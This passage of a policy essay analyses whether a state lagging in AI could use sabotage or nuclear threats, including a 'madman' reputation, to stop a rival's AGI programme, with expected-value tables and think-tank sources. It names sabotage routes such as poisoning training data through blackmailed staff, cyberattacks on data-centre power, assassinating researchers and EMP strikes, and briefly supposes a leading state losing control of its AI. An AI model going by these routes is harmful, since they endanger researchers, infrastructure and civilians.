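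Such a threat would be compellence, because the rival's programme is already running. As of September 2026, no government appears to have made one publicly. The closest wartime parallel involved conventional weapons. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the attack concerned the centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work, but did not mention AGI.

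The idea of attacking a rival's AI programme has reached Washington think tanks. In August, the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which urges American officials to rehearse when and how they might act to keep China from building AGI. In passages quoted by TechRadar, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, though TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes the report sound like a call for war.

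### What a lagging state has to fear

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's AI could threaten a state's survival. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could arrive quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become too large to close.

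A state with that lead might gain what they call "subnuclear dominance". It could, for example, destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival's nuclear weapons would still work. The worse possibility is a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader also escapes nuclear retaliation. Its sensors might find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or its defences might shoot down whatever survived a first strike. The rival would then have no second-strike capability and would have to accept the leader's terms.

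Hendrycks and colleagues add that the leading state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country. A lagging state could therefore want to stop its rival's programme even if it trusted the rival's intentions.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use an AI advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The United States faces a commitment problem, because a promise made now would have to hold after AGI had made it much more tempting to break. A financial penalty that looks severe today might look trivial after years of very rapid growth, and a future government might not share the present one's aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the lagging state is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get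 it, and whether the United States would use it to trample others.

Having private companies build the AI may not reassure a rival government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

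How much a state lagging in AI stands to lose depends largely on whether its nuclear arsenal would still protect it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think he could be right but are unsure. Nuclear weapons can run on simple technology that nobody can hack over a network, and the United States divides its own among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Better AI would not change the physics that limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries through churning seawater. Goldstein and Salib see more danger in the systems that transmit launch orders, which an AI might hack.

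In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon is more confident that deterrence would survive. A disarming strike needs an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, and the attacker can't rehearse it against the real enemy. The defender can add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the country leading in AI built a near-perfect missile defence, the defender could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into that country's cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officials in charge of the weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would then be among a country's five worst problems.

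Patell and Guest cite several writers, including Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), for a similar conclusion. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

On present knowledge, the sceptics have the stronger argument, because a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. An attack that destroyed 99% of a rival's 300 warheads would leave three, enough to destroy several cities. But their case rests on what engineers and physicists can now foresee, and a lagging state may not want to stake its survival on that. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. Fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if the strike was technically impossible.

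If the arsenal survives, the lagging state loses much less. Goldstein and Salib think that a United States that lost the AGI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They also think China's better conventional forces would probably win proxy wars. Fearon points to North Korea, whose small arsenal makes it very dangerous to invade even though the United States has a vastly larger economy and far more warheads.

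Instead of attacking, a lagging state that doubts its arsenal can also protect it better. It could let more officers order a launch, so that killing one leader would not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib also describe "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly overrides them, and a hidden stockpile that a desperate state could threaten to detonate in place. They consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous because of the increased risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

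### The lagging state's test

Suppose a lagging state has to choose between attacking now and letting its rival reach AGI. Four quantities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the rival's AGI leads to the lagging state's subjugation.
- *S* is what it loses if that happens.
- *a* is the chance that an attack prevents it.
- *W* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation.

If the state does nothing, its expected loss is *qS*. An attack prevents the subjugation with probability *a*, which saves *aqS* on average, but it costs *W*. A sane government attacks when

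*aqS* > *W*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an all-out nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm and subjugation would do 600, since most of the population would survive it. The state thinks subjugation is 50% likely and that an attack has a 30% chance of preventing it. The expected harm prevented by attacking is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 600, or 90. This is far less than 1,000, so the state should not start an all-out war.

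A sane government would not fight even at better odds. If it were certain of subjugation and certain that war would prevent it, it would still lose 1,000 to avoid losing 600. At the original odds, the loss from subjugation would have to be almost 6,700, nearly seven times the loss from war, before a sane government would fight.

A limited attack can pass the test. Suppose that sabotaging the programme, or bombing one data centre with conventional weapons, carries a 5% risk of all-out war. The expected loss is 50, which is less than 90. On these numbers the state should accept any step that has the same 30% chance of working and up to a 9% risk of all-out war. A limited attack might well be less effective, and with the risk still at 5%, it would stop being worthwhile if its chance of success fell below about 17%. This calculation also leaves out the attack's smaller harms, such as sanctions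 or conventional retaliation.

The table shows how the acceptable risk changes with the state's beliefs. Each row after the first changes only what it describes.

| What the lagging state believes | Value of *aqS* | Highest risk of all-out war it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 90 | 9% |
| The attack has only a 10% chance of working | 30 | 3% |
| Better protection for its arsenal cuts the chance of subjugation to 10% | 18 | 1.8% |
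| AGI would cost it influence abroad, but not its independence (*S* = 100) | 15 | 1.5% |
| The rival's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a loss ten times worse than nuclear war (*S* = 10,000) | 300 | 30% |

The fourth row is close to what Goldstein and Salib expect if deterrence survives, and in that case even the 5% risk in the example is too high. The third row shows that protecting the arsenal is an alternative to attacking the rival, because it reduces the danger without a war. The table leaves out the accidents that protecting the arsenal might cause.

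The last row is the main exception to the conclusion about all-out war. A government might calculate carefully and still think human extinction far worse than a nuclear war that some people would survive. If it also put the chance of extinction above one in three, it would pass the test even if the war were certain. This reasoning supports attacking any dangerous programme, including the government's own, so others would doubt a state that used it while still racing. To a rival that didn't share its fear of AI, the government would seem to have the extreme preferences that Ellsberg described.

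The original example also assumes that the lagging state is quite alarmed. Patell and Guest reason that the state has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that its rival will gain one, and that the rival would use it to subjugate the state. If it thought each of these was 80% likely given the previous ones, it would put the chance of subjugation at about 51%. At 50% for each, the chance would be 12.5%, and the state would then accept only about a 2% risk of all-out war.

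### When is a preventive attack most likely?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be worse off if it waits. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that shape the pressure for such attacks and apply it to three scenarios in which AGI might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that preventive war seems more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Both conclusions also appear in a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

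On this view, the leader is more likely to attack than the lagging state. One possible reason is that a state with AGI may expect its attack to work better and its losses to be smaller, which raises *a* and lowers *W* in the test. A lagging state has to attack while it is weaker in AI and the leader can still retaliate.

These conclusions are judgements about a situation that has never occurred, so they depend on how leaders will see AGI when it seems close. The newsletter Import AI summed up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely: "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Patell and Guest put Burdette and Demelash's estimate of the risk at the low end of current estimates and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

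The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* do little to support the high estimate. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both proposals targeted countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and the United States carried out neither. By contrast, a state lagging in AI would be attacking a rival that could already destroy its cities.

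Attitudes in Beijing also suggest that the danger is not immediate. According to most of the reports that the RAND political scientist Mazarr draws on in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

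Russia may be different because it has little prospect of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. This is speculation about Russian thinking, and there is reason to doubt it, because losing that hope would leave Russia with fewer options short of war but would not make nuclear war any less damaging to it.

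### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would use sabotage long before they considered nuclear war. In their view, any state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI superpowers are already in it.

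A rival would probably begin by spying on the project. Blackmailed employees or hackers could then tamper with the training data or the model so that it performed poorly for no obvious reason. Nobody can fully predict the result of a training run, which helps to hide this kind of damage. If secret methods failed, the rival could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then might use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are likely to be unnecessary. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger the population.

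"Superintelligence Strategy" says that, at the most extreme, a state might resort to "broader hostilities" or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A nuclear threat would fit that description. But the paper's proposal relies on sabotage and is partly meant to keep a conflict over AI from growing into nuclear war.

Sabotage passes the lagging state's test far more easily than war does. If a cyberattack carried a 1% risk of all-out war, its expected loss would be 10. In the original example, the attack would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 3% chance of preventing subjugation.

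### Can sabotage do enough?

Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He had made this objection earlier with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). If he is right, a lagging state would have to use nuclear weapons to stop a rival's whole programme by force, and a sane government would reject that option.

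In a September 2025 reply to the earlier essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily bury them out of reach of conventional weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building underground would take three to five times as long and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. They do not say how many sites an attacker would have to hit.

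The two sides are partly talking about different goals. Mazarr's objection is strong against a plan to destroy a great power's AI industry, while the reply makes a good case that a rival could delay that power's most advanced project. A delay might satisfy a country a few months behind, but it would do less for one that could never catch up, because the leader would repair the damage and carry on.

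Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise another problem with threatening sabotage. A state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what sabotage would have destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. The target's inequality from the earlier section gives the same answer, since the harm the target avoids by complying is no greater than what it concedes. A nuclear threat does not have this weakness, because the leading state would lose far more than its AI programme. The lagging state can therefore make a believable threat of sabotage that may not deter its rival, or a far more frightening nuclear threat that is hard to believe.

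Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if the leader continues its AI programme. The leader would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. If it refused all inspection and kept hardening its sites, its rivals would also learn more about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a leader that continues under pressure has not been coerced into stopping.

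Both threats also depend on a recognisable point at which the leader has gone too far. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there may never be a moment when one side must act or lose everything. He fears that under MAIM each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a conflict.

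Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause premature attacks, but they blame the AI race for this rather than their proposal. They suggest drawing the line at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They say most projections give rivals months or years to respond after that. They also think a threat can work without an exact line, since American generals have warned of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be. However, they agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would do little to shape a rival's expectations. The demand "stop your AGI programme" has the same problem, because the leading country would not know which work it had to stop.

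Some critics of MAIM would rather make AI programmes harder to attack. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the AI industry, and mutual promises not to attack it. RAND has published a related strategy, "AGI Rideout", which also relies on making the industry more resilient. In the test, resilience lowers an attack's chance of success, so it discourages both sabotage and war. It could also leave a frightened state with only its nuclear weapons to bargain with, which is one reason the promises would matter. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might see these measures as a drastic escalation.

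### Which threats would need a mad leader?

A lagging state can credibly threaten espionage or cyber sabotage without seeming mad, because governments already do both and the damage to the attacker is usually small. Conventional strikes on data centres are more dangerous, but a sane government might carry out a few if it feared subjugation and thought the risk of nuclear war was low.

A state can also threaten nuclear retaliation if an AGI-armed rival invades or tries to disarm it. This is ordinary deterrence, and it is believable because the state would be defending its own survival. The threat would discourage the rival from abusing its advantage but would not stop the rival's AI programme.

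A sane government could put pressure on the programme itself by using Schelling's method of raising the risk of a war that neither side wants, perhaps by putting its nuclear forces on alert or starting a confrontation elsewhere. In the original example, it would accept up to a 9% risk of war for a 30% chance of stopping the programme. The leader could believe in that danger without thinking anyone irrational, although neither government could measure the risk accurately or be sure of keeping it that low.

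A single nuclear strike on a remote data centre is harder to classify. It might kill few people, and the attacker could hope that the rival would not respond by destroying the attacker's cities. But no state has ever used a nuclear weapon on the territory of a nuclear-armed rival. It is hard to see how a government could be confident that the risk of all-out war was below 9%, so this threat would probably also need some appearance of madness.

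A threat to launch an all-out nuclear attack if a rival refuses a demand depends most clearly on the madman theory. With the numbers in the original example, the rival's leader would have to believe that the person making the threat considered subjugation nearly seven times worse than nuclear war, or might attack without weighing the consequences at all.

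## Could a reputation for madness make a nuclear threat over AI believable?

No government has publicly threatened nuclear war to stop a rival's AI programme, so any answer has to be inferred from other disputes, such as those over Vietnam, Berlin and Iraq. Those disputes suggest that a leader who seemed mad might frighten a rival into a short pause but probably could not make it give up AGI. The rival would lose too much by complying, and it would have to keep complying for years, during which the leader's reputation might fade or he might leave office.

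The five conditions drawn from Nixon's alert apply here too. The rival must notice the threat, know what it demands, believe it, be able to comply, and lose less by complying than by refusing.

### A clear threat with an unclear demand

The leader of a lagging state could easily make sure that his rival noticed the threat, for example by handing its ambassador a written ultimatum instead of sending a disguised signal like Nixon's. Keeping the ultimatum secret would also spare the rival a public humiliation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney points out that if China forced the United States to slow its work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), the American government could say it had done so because of its own worries about safety.

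The ultimatum would be harder to distinguish from earlier warnings, so Washington might take it for a bluff. Putin made more than two dozen nuclear threats over Ukraine, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

The demand is a bigger problem, because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI or how to tell when a rival is close to it. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, governments are unlikely to get comparable evidence when the first superintelligence appears, and may take time to accept that it exists.

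Delaney thinks even "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, is too gradual to be a clear line. The leading state could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so no single step would seem worth a war. He also gives two reasons why a threat might work anyway. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. China could also show where its limits were by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

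The comparison with Russian aircraft suits deterrence better than compellence. A pilot can avoid the danger by staying well away from them, but a country that already has a large AI programme needs to know how much of it to shut down. Starting with sabotage would make the demand clearer, but a government wouldn't need a reputation for madness to do that.

The leader could instead demand a limit that inspectors could check by counting, such as a maximum number of advanced chips in each data centre. But Mazarr expects the route to superintelligence to involve new training methods and new ways of linking chips, so such a limit might leave much of the research unrestricted.

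### Seeming mad about AI

In most circumstances, a sane government would not think an all-out nuclear attack over AI was justified, so a rival would believe the threat only if it thought the leader was irrational or had extreme values. If the leader's own laboratories were also trying to build AGI, the threat would be less believable, because he would look more like a competitor who wanted the lead than someone who found the technology intolerable. He could freeze his own work to seem sincere, but a state far behind would give up little by doing so, and a bluffer could easily do the same.

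Delaney lists the steps China might take, in order of severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. More severe steps include assassinating leading researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres. The most extreme are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States. He thinks escalating gradually could convince Washington that China was serious.

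That is probably right for the lower steps. But a leader who waits for a response after each step is visibly weighing the consequences. His caution may make the next step believable, but it makes the last one less so, because others would expect such a careful leader to stop short of suicide.

Some of the middle steps could start a nuclear war by accident. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would recognize as conventional. The Americans might fear such a mistake even if they didn't think anyone was mad.

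### Stopping private developers

Nixon needed Moscow to change another government's behaviour. A state that received an ultimatum over AI would only have to control developers on its own territory. That should be easier, although private companies do much of the development. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's. He thinks American companies are well placed to resist costly security measures they consider unnecessary.

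Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes what an orderly American slowdown would take. Officials would first specify when automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. According to the essay, this will be impossible without preparation now.

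A government facing a nuclear ultimatum could act more crudely, for example by cutting off electricity to the largest data centres. It could probably stop the biggest training runs quickly, but it would struggle to stop small teams or to withdraw models that developers had already published for anyone to download.

### What the leading state would give up

The target does better by complying when (*r* − *s*) × *L* > *V*, where *r* is the risk of attack if it refuses, *s* is the risk if it complies, *L* is its loss from war and *V* is the value of the concession. In the earlier example, *L* was 1,000 and *V* was 10, so *r* only had to be more than one percentage point higher than *s*.

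Suppose the leading state would lose 200 by giving up AGI. The risk of attack if it refuses must then be more than 20 percentage points higher than the risk if it complies. If a mad leader would attack 30% of the time after a refusal and never after compliance, the leading state must believe there is more than a 67% chance that he is mad. The table shows how this required probability rises with the size of the concession, and how it changes if a mad leader might also attack after compliance.

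| What the target gives up (*V*) | Gap in risk needed | Belief in madness needed if he never attacks after compliance | Belief needed if he attacks 5% of the time after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 1% | over 3.3% | over 4% |
| 50 | over 5% | over 17% | over 20% |
| 100 | over 10% | over 33% | over 40% |
| 200 | over 20% | over 67% | over 80% |
| 300 | over 30% | no belief is enough | no belief is enough |

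Even a faint suspicion that a rival is mad enough to start a nuclear war can persuade a state to give up a province, because the war would be so much worse than the loss. The same suspicion is unlikely to persuade the leading state in AI to give up AGI if it values AGI at a large fraction of what it would lose in a war. The lagging state does not gain a clear advantage when the technology looks more powerful. It becomes more desperate, which makes its threat easier to believe, but the leading state also has more to lose by complying.

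To raise a government's estimate of the chance that he was mad from the 1% in the earlier example to 67%, a leader would have to do something so dangerous that only about one sane bluffer in 250 would copy it.

The figure of 200, which makes nuclear war five times as bad as giving up AGI, is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If the leading state thought war was 50 times as bad, a suspicion of just under 7% would be enough. Delaney notes that the American public does not consider a decisive advantage over China a key priority and would want to avoid a nuclear war, although hawks might see compliance as weakness. *V* would also be smaller if the leading state feared losing control of its own AI, since stopping would then make the state safer.

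### The best case for the threat

The threat would be most persuasive if the normally careful leader of a relatively weak state made one exceptional demand and was moderate about everything else. McManus's corrected results suggest that a slight reputation for madness can help a challenger with less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

A leader who expected a rival's AGI to end his country's independence might sincerely prefer a terrible war, and the rival could see why. He would not need to act mad to make his threat believable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

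Suppose the leading state thought that the leader threatening it, if sincere, would certainly attack if it refused and would never attack if it complied. It should then give up AGI if it was more than 20% sure that he was sincere. If he asked only for a pause that his own country would join, *V* might fall to 50, which would lower the threshold to 5%. The leading state might well agree, though partly because he had asked for so little.

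McManus's data are a weak basis for expecting this to work. They come from ordinary disputes, few of which involved nuclear threats. A demand to close an AI programme would also be an attempt to change the status quo. When she looked only at the 491 disputes in which the challenger was attempting this, neither a slight nor a strong reputation for madness had a clear effect on whether targets resisted. She did not test weak challengers separately in those disputes, so the result does not refute her finding about them.

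A state that is behind in AI may still be powerful in other ways. North Korea would fall well below the 40% line against the United States, but China probably would not. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* includes an experiment in which American citizens considered a fictional dispute with China. They were more likely to accept China's demands when both its threats and its promises were credible. As the paper's theory predicts, greater Chinese power made the threats more credible but the promises less so. A powerful state that lagged in AI would therefore already have trouble making its promises believable, and a reputation for madness would add to that trouble.

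### How the leading state might respond

The leading state's easiest response is to doubt the threat and continue its programme past the deadline. It might also speed up. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could use it to prevent the attack.

Suppose a madman has a 30% chance of attacking during the year after a refusal and is equally likely to do so at any time. If the leading state expects AGI to protect it after six months, it thinks refusing carries a risk of only 15%. That is less than the 20% needed to make it comply, so it would refuse even if it were certain that he was mad. James Fearon argues that deterrence would survive AGI, which suggests that the state would be wrong to expect this protection. But an optimistic government might still count on it and speed up its AGI programme in response to a threat meant to stop it.

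Another response is to make the programme harder to destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their priorities are avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keeping American leaders' options open afterwards, rather than winning the race or slowing it down.

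In his chapter in the earlier collection, Mueller describes how a country could make itself resilient by hiding its facilities, protecting them against missiles and hackers, and keeping spare capacity at home or in allied countries, so that losing one site would not stop everything. He warns that the country would have to pay for most of this in advance, might slow its own research, and could still leave weak points for an attacker to choose from.

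These measures protect data centres, so they would do little to reduce the losses from an attack on cities. They might still make an attack less likely if the leader has extreme preferences about AGI, because he would be attacking to stop it and would have less reason to attack a programme that would survive. An erratic leader acting out of rage might attack anyway.

Dispersal might also fail against high-altitude nuclear explosions. Delaney thinks a few of these could damage the power grid and electronics over a very wide area and set American AI back by years, but he considers China much less likely to attempt this than a cyberattack.

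The leading state could also make its own nuclear threat. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country can counter any coercive threat over a matter it considers important enough by raising the risk of nuclear war or using a few nuclear weapons. Each government would then have to judge how much danger the other would accept. The leading state might accept a great deal of danger to protect its AGI programme.

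A first strike would be the most dangerous response. If the state leading in AI thought the leader making the threat was irrational about everything, it might expect a war whatever it did, as the Bush administration came to expect with Saddam. A strike on a large arsenal would probably leave enough weapons for a devastating reply, but a government might be more tempted to attack a small one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. A reputation for madness would probably reduce stability further, because it would give the rival another reason to strike early.

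Delaney is more optimistic about the lagging state's chances of slowing its rival. His essay examines mutual assured AI malfunction, the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would use attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

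These are one researcher's judgements, and they do not assume that anyone seems mad. Delaney expects a determined China could be fairly effective without using nuclear weapons. His estimate somewhat supports the idea that pressure could slow a rival's programme, but it does not show that a madman's nuclear ultimatum would do so.

### Keeping the rival from starting again

When the Soviet Union shipped its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, the United States could watch them leave. A country that stops an AI programme still has its researchers and probably its chips, so it can start again. The threat would have to keep working for years, and the leader would need a way to tell whether his rival was complying.

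Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and inspections thorough enough to distinguish them could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Delaney adds that, without a reliable way to verify an agreement, each side is under pressure to break it first.

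Poor verification especially hurts a leader with a reputation for madness. If he cannot tell whether his rival has stopped, he may attack after it has complied, which raises *s*. With *V* at 200, a madman who attacked 30% of the time after refusal and 10% after compliance would get nothing, even from a rival certain he was mad. A rival that hid its data centres to protect them would also make it harder for him to verify that it had stopped.

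Libya shows why a target might worry about what happens after a deal. American assurances seem to have helped persuade Qaddafi to give up his early nuclear weapons programme in 2003, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. Eight years later, the United States used military force against his regime. A state that gave up AGI but kept its nuclear weapons would be safer than Libya, but it would still have to consider what its rival might demand next.

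The leader's reputation might not last as long as the agreement needed to. McManus thinks Putin's reputation for madness faded because he never used nuclear weapons. A leader whose rival complied would have no occasion to prove he had been serious, and years of ordinary diplomacy could make him look saner. The rival could then test him by restarting small projects, much as Western governments sent Ukraine one new kind of weapon at a time.

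He might also leave office before AGI arrives. Mueller expects that both the United States and China will probably have new leaders by then. A successor would inherit the nuclear weapons but not necessarily the reputation for madness. An automated launch system could outlast the leader who built it, but it would need a way to detect a forbidden AI programme, and nobody has agreed on what such a programme would look like.

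A rival that expected the leader to be gone in two years might treat compliance as a two-year delay. That would make *V* smaller and a pause easier to win, but the rival could resume work when he left. The lagging state would be safer afterwards only if it had used the time to protect its arsenal, catch up, or negotiate limits that both countries had their own reasons to keep.
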